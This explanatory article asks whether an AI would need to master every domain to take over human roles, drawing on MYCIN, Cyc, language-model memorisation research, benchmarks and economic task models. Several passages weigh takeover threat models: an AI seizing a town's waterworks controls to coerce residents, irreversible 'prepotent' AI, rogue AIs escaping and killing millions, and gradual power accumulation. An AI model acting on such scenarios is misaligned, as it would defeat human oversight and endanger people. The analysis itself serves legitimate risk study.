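# Would an AI system need to master every domain of human knowledge to take over human roles?

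## What does the argument claim, and what does "taking over" mean?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems come to hold the place that people now hold, whether at work, in government or on the planet as a whole. Writers who take the idea seriously disagree about how likely it is, how fast it would happen and what abilities machines would need. One sceptical argument is that, to displace people, a machine would have to match them across the enormous range of knowledge that human society depends on, and make fewer mistakes than they do. On this view, a machine that excelled in some fields and failed in others would remain a tool. Critics reply that a system strong in only a few fields could still put people out of work, seize control of something vital or kill on a large scale. The dispute remains unsettled, partly because the two sides often mean different things by "taking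 over".

### Domains, roles and degrees of generality

A domain is a field of knowledge or skill, such as virology, contract law or plumbing. A task is one piece of work, such as drafting a lease or clearing a drain. A role is the set of tasks and responsibilities that a person holds, such as a job or a public office. Few roles draw on only one domain. A plumber has to know pipes, but also has to price jobs, drive a van and calm customers whose kitchens have flooded. A system's coverage is the share of the relevant domains or tasks that it can handle at a useful standard.

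A specialised system, often called narrow, is capable in one or a few domains and useless outside them. A general system is capable across many domains, including some it was not specifically built for. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, the machine learning researcher Krakovna (2015) gives chess and the quiz show Jeopardy as typical domains for narrow AI, and describes general AI as able to perform most of the tasks that humans can. A system could therefore meet her definition and still be unable to do some of those tasks. She would expect general AI to threaten human existence even if an "intelligence explosion", the runaway process in which machines design ever better machines, were impossible.

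Generality comes in degrees. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that is more general than a chess program but far less general than a person. The learning procedure that had mastered the board game Go reached world-champion strength at chess within a day, and then did the same at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It could not have learned to invent rockets, because it learns by playing against itself many times and observing its mistakes, and rocketry is not a game it can play that way.

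An AI system's abilities can also be jagged, meaning that it beats experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. *The bullseye framework*, an essay by a computational physicist who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, argues that this is likely because developers remove the flaws that hurt a system in its domain of focus and leave the others alone. Similarly, Bobby Fischer's belief in wild conspiracies did not harm his chess.

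The answer also depends on what counts as one system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies the term to any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate. On that usage, a thousand specialised programs with a dispatcher are a single system with wide coverage, because some programs can handle what others can't. *The bullseye framework* describes such a future, in which machines eventually beat people at every task, but a different machine is best at each. The first "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in that future is a manager that passes requests to specialists.

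### The argument in four steps

No single writer sets out the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction from claims that sceptics have made separately.

1. To replace people, a system must handle every domain that their work draws on.
2. Human roles, taken together, draw on all domains.
3. The system must also err less than people do, because one weak domain is enough to let people correct it or stop it.
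4. So a system with gaps cannot take over.

The word "handle" in step 1 could mean that a system must already hold the knowledge, as in the hand-coded knowledge bases of earlier AI, or that it may learn it when needed. Published claims about breadth are also weaker than step 1. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), an AI system "might need" deep understanding across domains before it could be a major source of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Its example is a system that tries to invent and deploy advanced nanotechnology. Such a system might have to understand scientific papers, plan and interpret experiments, and model the behaviour of people and other actors. Those abilities are broad, but they fall well short of all human knowledge and don't include plumbing, for example.

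One commenter on *The bullseye framework* comes closer to the full claim, though the argument covers only eight abilities, far fewer than "every domain". Another commenter had listed these as abilities that developers may well train into future systems, and they include strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering and running large organisations. The first commenter replied that an agent trying to conquer the world would have to be close to the best at all eight, and thought this very unlikely because no human manages it.

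Step 2 is true of humanity as a whole but not of any one person. No virologist is also a master plumber, a judge and a concert pianist. A system therefore needs to master every domain only if it is to replace everyone, and a defender of the argument needs to explain why replacing fewer people would not count as taking over.

Step 3 claims that a dangerous machine must be better than people at avoiding errors, and predicts that people will find its weak spot and use it. Members of an online forum were already disputing the first claim in 2013. In the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, a sceptic holds both views, arguing that subjugating humanity would take "perfection across a range of fields" and that nobody is going to debug the geopolitical skills of a machine meant for making paperclips. But an error stops a machine only if people notice it in time and still have the means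 to act on it, so the outcome depends on people's ability to respond as well as on the machine's error rate.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

An old example from medicine shows the intuition behind the argument in its strongest form. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) examines MYCIN, an "expert system", or program meant to embody a specialist's knowledge of one field. MYCIN advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It took the patient's age and sex, symptoms, suspected organisms and laboratory results as input, matched them against a set of rules, and recommended a course of antibiotics. Within this domain, by McCarthy's account, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as experts in bacterial disease when the experts worked in the same way.

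McCarthy then considered what would happen if a user told MYCIN that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. Under the heading *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy attributes this to fluid loss from the damaged intestines while the antibiotic is still killing the bacteria.

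MYCIN used its rules to choose a treatment directly from the findings, without predicting what would happen to the patient next. A doctor could not ask the program what bad effects penicillin might have. The rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

MYCIN's failure supports step 1 better than a list of missing skills would, because it shows that a gap in one domain can spoil work in another. The program failed on a question about bacteria and antibiotics, its own subject, because it lacked the ordinary idea that a patient can die while a treatment is still working. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't indicate when a case lies outside it. He suggested that a more independent medical program might also need to draw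 conclusions from a patient's appearance, know how objects fall and spill, and allow for a patient who refuses a foul-tasting medicine until somebody convinces him that he needs it.

Similar failures have occurred since MYCIN. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Most predictive models in such settings are simple statistical ones, so the episode is weak evidence about the most advanced AI. It does show that a tool can do well on its developer's own tests and still perform poorly in practice.

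McCarthy accepted that a program with gaps can be useful. Answering questions after the lecture, under the heading *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said that the need for common sense is not a truism, since MYCIN and chess programs do useful things without it. With MYCIN, the physician was to supply the common sense, and would presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment too. This is a small-scale example of step 3, with a competent person there to catch the program's error. An earlier draft of his, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), makes the general point that until programs have some common sense, a human must use his own to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation.

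But suppose the physician leaves and the patient follows MYCIN's advice. The patient dies, and MYCIN has failed to replace a doctor, as we would expect from the argument. The gap in the program's knowledge keeps it from filling the doctor's role but doesn't limit the harm it can do.

### Harm may need far less than replacement

Critics of the argument build on that difference. A system has to get a great many things right to do a person's work, but one strong ability, or one error in the wrong place, may be enough to do harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* gives the example of a virus that kills a large organism. The virus takes the host's cells apart for material to copy itself, and the host dies as a side effect. The virus only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system, which is a problem in a single domain, and need not be more intelligent than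 its host in any general sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. ARCHES does not start from that concept, because a system could threaten human existence without all the competencies in the definition. Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI risk, calls abilities that could each make a system dangerous "crucial capabilities". Some people who expect no general AI soon also separate the two questions. In the discussion of *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, one of them treats the capability to destroy humanity as largely separate from the full range of human cognition. The virus example shows only that something with a narrow ability can destroy a larger organism in nature. Whether a computer program could do similar damage depends on the kind of harm and on what obstacles the program would face.

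### Four outcomes under one name

"Taking over" can mean filling one job, doing nearly all jobs, taking control against people's will, or causing a catastrophe without governing anything. A town of twenty thousand people with a single waterworks can illustrate how much the range of knowledge an AI system would need differs among these meanings.

An AI system that takes over the bookkeeper's job at the waterworks needs to know accounting, the billing software and some tax law, and needs enough tact to answer complaints. It can know nothing about chemistry, nursing or roofing. Step 1 applies only to the domains of that one role, and step 2 is irrelevant.

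To do nearly all the jobs in the town, machines must also nurse the sick, mend roofs, teach small children and dig up broken mains. Coverage must therefore be nearly complete, including physical work, and steps 1 and 2 hold almost as written. The argument is strongest for this meaning of "taking over", although many specialised systems could together provide that coverage.

Control against people's will requires a different ability, the power to overrule people who go on doing the work. Suppose a system takes control of the valves and passwords at a town's waterworks and supplies water only to households that obey. The system cannot nurse anyone or mend a roof, but it doesn't need to, because nurses and roofers do that work under its orders. Human rulers have likewise depended on people with skills they lacked. The system does need to be able to stop the townspeople from cutting its power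 or digging their own wells.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* precisely defines the planetary version of this case. It calls an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans then living could reverse or stop the change, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should. The second condition is very demanding, and step 3 is a serious objection to claims that a technology meets it, because a technology is not prepotent if people can find and exploit a weakness in time.

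Mastering every domain of knowledge would not by itself give an AI system control if people still controlled the material resources. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points to Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing, whose discoveries helped the Allies win the Second World War but who gained no significant political power from it. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman commanded the resources and stayed in charge. A rogue AI would likewise begin with far fewer material resources than governments and large corporations.

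A system could cause a disaster in the town without doing anybody's job or giving anybody orders. The water would only have to become unsafe without anybody finding out in time. One domain might be enough, and the cause might be a plain malfunction. A catastrophe in Sotala's sense is much larger, serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million deaths as the lower threshold. A single skill that could harm twenty thousand people might fall far short of harming ten million. *The bullseye framework* argues that world domination by AI is very unlikely, but it includes the case of a flawed rogue AI that kills ten million people before anyone stops it. It presents this case, which is a catastrophe by Sotala's measure, as a failed takeover and a "warning shot" that leads to regulation and better security.

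AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* first sets out the case it goes on to question, including two routes by which people could lose control of the future. Superhuman systems might destroy humanity rapidly, or they might gradually gather power and resources. On the gradual route, taking over the bookkeeper's job could be an early step towards controlling the valves.

People disagree about how far apart the outcomes are. The sceptic in the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* thinks an AI would need far less ability to escape and attack humanity than to subjugate it, and expects a great many systems to reach only the lower level. An opponent there doubts that the gap is so large, because Go programs went from beating some good players to beating the best in a few months. If the sceptic is right, each system in between would confirm step 4, since it has gaps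 and cannot take over, but it might kill a large number of people in the attempt.

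## Does a system have to hold all human knowledge in advance?

Read strictly, step 1 means that somebody must put the knowledge into a machine before it can do the work. Many AI researchers tried to build systems this way in the 1970s and 1980s. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of expert systems, held that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its subject, and much less from its method of reasoning.

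Getting the knowledge into the program was slow. An engineer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into if-then rules, tried the rules on cases and came back with questions when the program got one wrong. Specialists often could not say which rules they followed. Feigenbaum called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. If machines could learn only this way, covering every human domain would take an enormous number of interviews, and the argument would be very strong.

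### Cyc

Douglas Lenat made the most determined attempt to write down what people know. Before that, he wrote the Automated Mathematician (1976), which started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), then returned to elementary arithmetic and stopped making progress. A successor, EURISKO, could also invent rules of thumb but had similar limits. Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge.

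In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a database of common sense that his staff entered by hand in formal logic. In a later talk, *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat said computers "make fine idiot savants" but lack the millions of pieces of general knowledge that people fall back on. Lenat (1995) described Cyc as an expert system whose domain covers all everyday objects and actions. Its entries included that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter while half a table is not a table. Textbooks and dictionaries are unlikely to contain such statements, so Lenat's team could not simply copy them out.

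By 1995 the team had put 100 person-years into the work. According to the article's abstract, *CYC* then had roughly 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms, and had inferred millions more statements from them. Liu writes in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, that after forty years it had 30 million rules and had taken 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years to build.

Even Cyc did not need to hold every fact it could use. Suppose a biologist wants a program to conclude that no mouse is a moose, and likewise for every other pair among ten thousand groups of living things. Stating each pair separately would take on the order of a hundred million entries. Ten thousand entries about which group belongs to which, plus one general rule that groups don't overlap unless one contains the other, give the same conclusions. Lenat wanted to enter only enough knowledge by hand for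 Cyc to start reading and asking questions by itself.

Cyc never reached that point, but it found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes its use at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type a request for patients with a certain complication and get a list with the reasoning behind each choice. Liu finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence, but also complains of the company's secrecy, which makes any verdict less certain. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, is kinder and calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself. Forty years of work on Cyc are good evidence that entering knowledge by hand is a poor way to build broad ability, but they would suggest that broad ability is unattainable only if there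 were no other way to build it.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the value of content

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about Cyc as part of a longer debate on whether an AI could suddenly improve itself far beyond everyone else, a leap known in slang as "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later scored their predictions.

Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from accumulated content, including a society's practices and habits as well as the facts in its books. He argued that ordinary people would outcompete humans who had better-designed brains but were isolated in a forest, because ordinary people have so much more to build on. He therefore found Lenat's plan reasonable. If knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat believed, he expected other serious AI projects to import Cyc's database.

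Yudkowsky answered that Cyc held almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random label and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. In Cyc, a statement that a cat is on a mat would become a statement about meaningless labels, and Yudkowsky thought it had never been more than that, apart from some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that the test was not a fair measure of knowledge, because replacing all of a person's words with random ones would also leave them unable to converse.

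Yudkowsky put more weight on the design of the mind. He argued that humans outcompete animals that have been competing for millions of years longer because humans have better brains, and that a well-designed machine could skip much of the knowledge people have accumulated. He later cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. Hanson called this a very small piece of evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much knowledge. Go is also unusually well suited to learning by self-play. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, in which players can't see the whole map, did start by learning from human games.

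The scorecard gives Yudkowsky the point on Cyc, since advanced AI systems have not needed its database. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind or in the wrong format. The scorecard leaves open the value of human content in general but leans slightly towards Hanson, because developers train models such as GPT-4 on a large share of everything people have written. Hanson seems to have been right that content matters and wrong about how machines would get it. Neither man's view supports the strict reading of step 1. A machine could read what people have written, or work some of it out again, without anyone encoding it.

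### How a language model acquires breadth

A language model learns from text by predicting it. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, start out random. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment (a "token"). A training procedure then changes each parameter slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. Predicting the end of "the patient had a fever and a stiff" requires some medical knowledge, and predicting the next clause of a lease requires some legal knowledge. The developers choose the text, but they don't have to interview a doctor or a lawyer or write any rules.

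A language model cannot store all the text it is trained on. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. In the paper's experiments, small models trained on more and more text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then kept less about each passage and learned more general patterns that they could reuse. A model that has learned how powers work can give the value of 2 to the power of 100 without having stored that answer.

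Some facts, however, can't be inferred from patterns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tracks successive models' knowledge of Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, several models could name challenges from multiple years. The models probably gained this knowledge without anyone setting out to add Hackergame as a domain.

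### How much would fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They invented large numbers of people, gave each random details such as a birth date, university and employer, and turned these into short biographies. Because they had generated the facts, they could calculate how many bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) were needed to record them. They then trained models of many sizes and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum it must have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter and varied little between model designs, as long as each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training.

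For a model with a trillion parameters, the arithmetic is:

10¹² parameters × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹² bits = 2.5 × 10¹¹ bytes = 250 gigabytes

Other experiments give different constants. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter, using a different family of small models and randomly assigned labels.

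| Source | What the models had to memorise | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity of a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | 2 | 250 GB |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 450 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 98 GB |

English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in February 2024. At roughly six bytes per word, that is about 27 gigabytes of plain text, so even the lowest figure in the table is more than three times as large. Text also takes up more room than the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters, and a trillion parameters could hold over 140 times as much. Even if this rough estimate is ten times too low, the knowledge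 would still fit easily in a trillion parameters.

All three constants come from models far smaller than a trillion parameters, so the totals are extrapolations. Training also stores facts less efficiently than the totals suggest. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20 at the same number of exposures. Labeling the useful text with its source, such as a web address, reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

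Li's results show the same weakness in working models. The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and some of the hardest ask for a computer scientist's field and one real paper, system, employer or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer these questions about researchers with between 10 and 50 citations. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of percentage points to recall. Across 100 models with known release dates, Li found no clear sign that newer models recall more such facts than older ones of the same size, although developers have been fitting skills such as reasoning into ever smaller models. Li, who works at the company Pine AI, is the preprint's only author, and the estimates for individual models are coarse. But the results are a good reason to doubt that any model will soon hold every fact in its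 parameters.

### Looking things up, using tools and learning on the job

A language model can look up information it hasn't learned, much as a plumber reads the manual for an unfamiliar boiler. To make this possible, developers connect the model to a search system, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the text the model is working on. Research that Li reviewed found that models are unreliable on little-known facts when they answer from memory, and that retrieval succeeds in cases where memory fails. A firm can also update the documents being searched without retraining the model.

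Tools can supply skills as well as facts. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which cannot multiply 317 by 913. The developers explain that most people can't do it either. A person can use a calculator, and so can a language model, by writing the multiplication in a form that another program accepts. The model can also use a chess engine or a tax package without information about how it works, but it must be able to judge when to use the program and whether the answer makes sense.

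When no manual or tool exists, a system can learn on the job. A model can pick up a procedure from a few worked examples in its input and apply it for the rest of the session, with no change to its parameters. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers should measure how quickly a system learns something new, instead of compiling ever longer lists of things it can already do.

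These substitutes all depend on a system recognising what it lacks. MYCIN would not have looked up cholera, because nothing in its rules indicated that the case was outside its scope. A model that confidently makes up the name of a Hackergame challenge has a similar problem, even when a search would have found the correct name.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar surroundings. The test puts a system into small game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has to work out the goal by trying actions and watching what happens. Knowledge of virology or contract law does not help. People can solve all of the environments.

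When the test came out, the best AI systems scored almost nothing. The April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives a top score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so the lower score, 62.7%, is fairer for comparing models, and the foundation uses it for that purpose. The foundation's Provider Adapter harness let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing context, the record of earlier events that a model has in front of it. A firm using Astra can use those features too, so the higher score may be the better guide to what a complete system can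 do.

Either score is strong evidence that a machine can do things nobody encoded in it, but weaker evidence about jobs. Someone exploring a small game loses little by making a mistake and soon sees the result, whereas a tax adviser may not learn of an error for years.

### Breadth in machines and in people

Other tests measure how broad a system's existing knowledge is. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in 2025, has 2,500 expert-level questions from more than a hundred academic subjects. Leading models scored below 10% at the time, and later ones have done much better. No person could expect to score well across the whole exam, because experts wrote the questions for their own specialities. But the questions have short, checkable answers, and a system could do well without being able to manage a hospital ward or mend a pipe.

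*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored just under 60% overall. It did well on knowledge and mathematics but scored essentially zero on storing new long-term memories. More capable models have come out since.

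Marcus, one of the co-authors, warns in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that developers can game benchmarks and that the scoring weights are fairly arbitrary. He hopes other researchers will revise the measure as better tests appear. The weights matter here because an average can hide a serious gap. For example, a high score in mathematics does not make up for a zero in memory if the job depends on remembering last month's decisions.

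Even a perfect score would not mean mastery of every domain, since no well-educated adult has that. Yampolskiy adds that people cannot simply copy their skills to each other, whereas software can, at least in theory, have a combination of abilities that no one person has.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and call human generality an illusion. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they rarely notice the tasks they can't do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. Ordinary computers beat him easily, so they consider him good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. Evolution equipped humans to learn the things that helped them survive, and there are many other tasks they can't learn however long they practise.

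Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their chess example gives this limited support, because being worse than a computer at chess is different from being unable to learn it. Carlsen could presumably have learned law or plumbing instead, and that flexibility is what most people mean by generality. Both sides describe people as learners with limited time, and on neither account did anyone have to master every domain to run a society.

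### What the argument keeps

Some knowledge is hard to get from text. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot state, and it was one reason interviews with experts went so slowly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives examples such as how to swing an axe, calm a crying baby or run a large team of scientists. Books describe all of these, but a reader who has never held an axe will still swing it badly. Language models may pick up some unstated knowledge from the many texts whose writers took it for granted. For physical skills, a machine probably also needs practice with a body or in a good simulation.

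Firms also have knowledge that they never publish. The staff of a waterworks may know which valve sticks in cold weather and which customer always disputes the bill. Some of this knowledge is in company files, and a system can look it up if the owners give it access. The Cleveland Clinic project likewise had to add new information to Cyc before doctors could use it to find patients. The rest of a firm's unpublished knowledge is in the heads of employees, who may have no reason to share it with a machine that could replace them.

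Language models are weak at long-term learning even when information is plentiful. An ordinary model's parameters stay the same between conversations, so a correction made in one has no effect on the next unless other software stores it. Developers can save notes and feed them back in, and Astra's higher score suggests that managing context well helps a lot over the length of a game. But a job can last for decades, and much of what an experienced worker learns in that time is tacit, so it never gets into the notes.

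## How much of a job must a system cover to replace the person who does it?

Some of what an experienced employee knows never reaches a machine, so even a very capable system may leave part of a job undone. Someone then has to do the rest, though not necessarily the person who had the job before, and the employer may need far fewer people to do it. Economists study this by treating a job as a bundle of tasks and asking how the tasks affect each other.

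### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. They scored each occupation as a whole. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) broke those scores down by task, using O\*NET, the US government's database of what workers do. In the same year Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used surveys in which workers reported their own tasks, and estimated for the OECD that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. People with the same job title did different things, and most of them did something that computers could not.

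Both percentages predate today's language models, so they are of little use as forecasts now. Counting tasks also doesn't measure how much each task matters. If a machine can do 90% of the tasks in each of two jobs, the remaining 10% may be trivial in one job, while in the other the rest of the work may be useless without it.

### The O-ring model

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer borrowed the name for a model of production that he published in 1993. In the model, each task has a quality between 0 (worthless) and 1 (perfect), and the value of the output depends on all the qualities multiplied together:

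output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If each of ten tasks is done at a quality of 0.95, output is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60 of the maximum. If the quality of one task drops to 0.5 while the other nine stay the same, output falls to 0.95⁹ × 0.5, or about 0.32. Output therefore falls by nearly half, although average quality falls only from 0.95 to 0.905.

If a job has ten tasks and its output is the product of the scores on each, a machine that scores 0.99 on nine tasks and 0.3 on the tenth produces about 0.27. A person who scores 0.95 on all ten produces about 0.60, more than twice as much. In this example, one weak task is enough to keep the machine from replacing the person.

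An employer can also give the tenth task to a person and the other nine to the machine. Output is then 0.99⁹ × 0.95, or about 0.87, which is higher than either could achieve alone. The person's task also becomes more valuable. Raising its quality from 0.5 to 0.95 adds 0.28 to output when the other nine tasks are at 0.95, and 0.41 when they are at 0.99. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which David Autor, a labour economist, makes the same point, that when a machine makes some steps in a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps gain in value.

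Frey now makes a similar argument in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*. He writes that people will move to whatever bottlenecks are left, such as running clinical trials after a machine has proposed a drug. He adds that to make people unnecessary, a machine would have to outperform people who use such a machine themselves.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) adds the worker's time to Kremer's model. Suppose a clerk has eight hours a day for two tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.1 to its quality. If the clerk spends four hours on each, multiplying the two qualities gives an output of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.3, below the clerk's 0.4, the clerk can spend all eight hours on the other and reach 0.8. Output then rises to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Using machines of quality 0.3 for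 both tasks would give only 0.09. To replace the clerk without lowering output, a machine would have to reach 0.8 on the second task, twice the clerk's original quality.

A machine can take over some of a job's tasks before it is as good as the worker at any task, but replacing the worker entirely is harder than a comparison with the worker's old performance would suggest. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise a worker's pay, and that indices that only add up a job's automatable tasks overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

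### Weak links and the speed of the whole

Slow tasks limit output in much the same way as bad ones. Suppose a job takes ten hours and a machine can speed up nine of them. However fast the machine becomes, the last hour still takes an hour, so the same person can finish at most ten times as many jobs as before. If the machine speeds up its 90% of the work by a factor of s, the overall gain is:

gain = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ s)

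| Speed-up of the automated 90% | Overall gain in output |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a version of this idea to the whole US economy. They assume that more of one task makes up poorly for less of another (an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one). Under this assumption, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. Scarce tasks like this one are the "weak links".

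Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in US private business up to 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had. The estimate depends partly on a measurement they call "heroic", in which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when.

Jones and Tonetti project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This happens only when machines take over the last weak links. Their work therefore supports steps 1 and 2 for the economy as a whole, because covering almost all tasks makes far less difference than covering all of them.

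The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti's draft of 29 March 2026 includes a warning that the numbers may change. Earlier that month, Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quoted the paper as predicting 4% higher output by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cited a scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine.

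Weak links may also be temporary. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve as data accumulate and firms put more capital into tasks for which data are scarce. In the model, every task is automated in the long run, even though no task can substitute for another. This result holds only if machine productivity grows without limit as data grow, which is a strong assumption for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge.

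Jones and Tonetti expect smoother automation than Gans and Goldfarb do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm compares the cost of a machine and a worker for each task separately, and switches to the machine when the costs are equal. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, which rises later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their historical data. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the switch can bring a gain immediately because it frees the worker's time, and automating one task changes how worthwhile it is to automate the next. A firm may therefore wait years and then automate several tasks together.

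Neither model is much reason to expect less harm. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the risks arrive sooner, since damage to one link can do great harm. His examples are a bad actor using an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Occupations that survived

The economist James Bessen compared the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census with those that still existed in 2010. He found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely due to automation. Others disappeared because demand fell, as with boarding-house keepers, or because the technology they used became obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

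Bessen's count supports the argument, since sixty years of computers and industrial robots almost never automated a whole occupation. But an occupation counts as surviving even if only a tenth of its workers remain. Jones and Tonetti list typists and travel agents, along with elevator operators, as workers who were once everywhere, yet typists and travel agents count as survivors because some still exist.

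Automation can also increase the number of workers. In Bessen's best-known example, nineteenth-century machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. This made cloth much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that the number of weavers grew.

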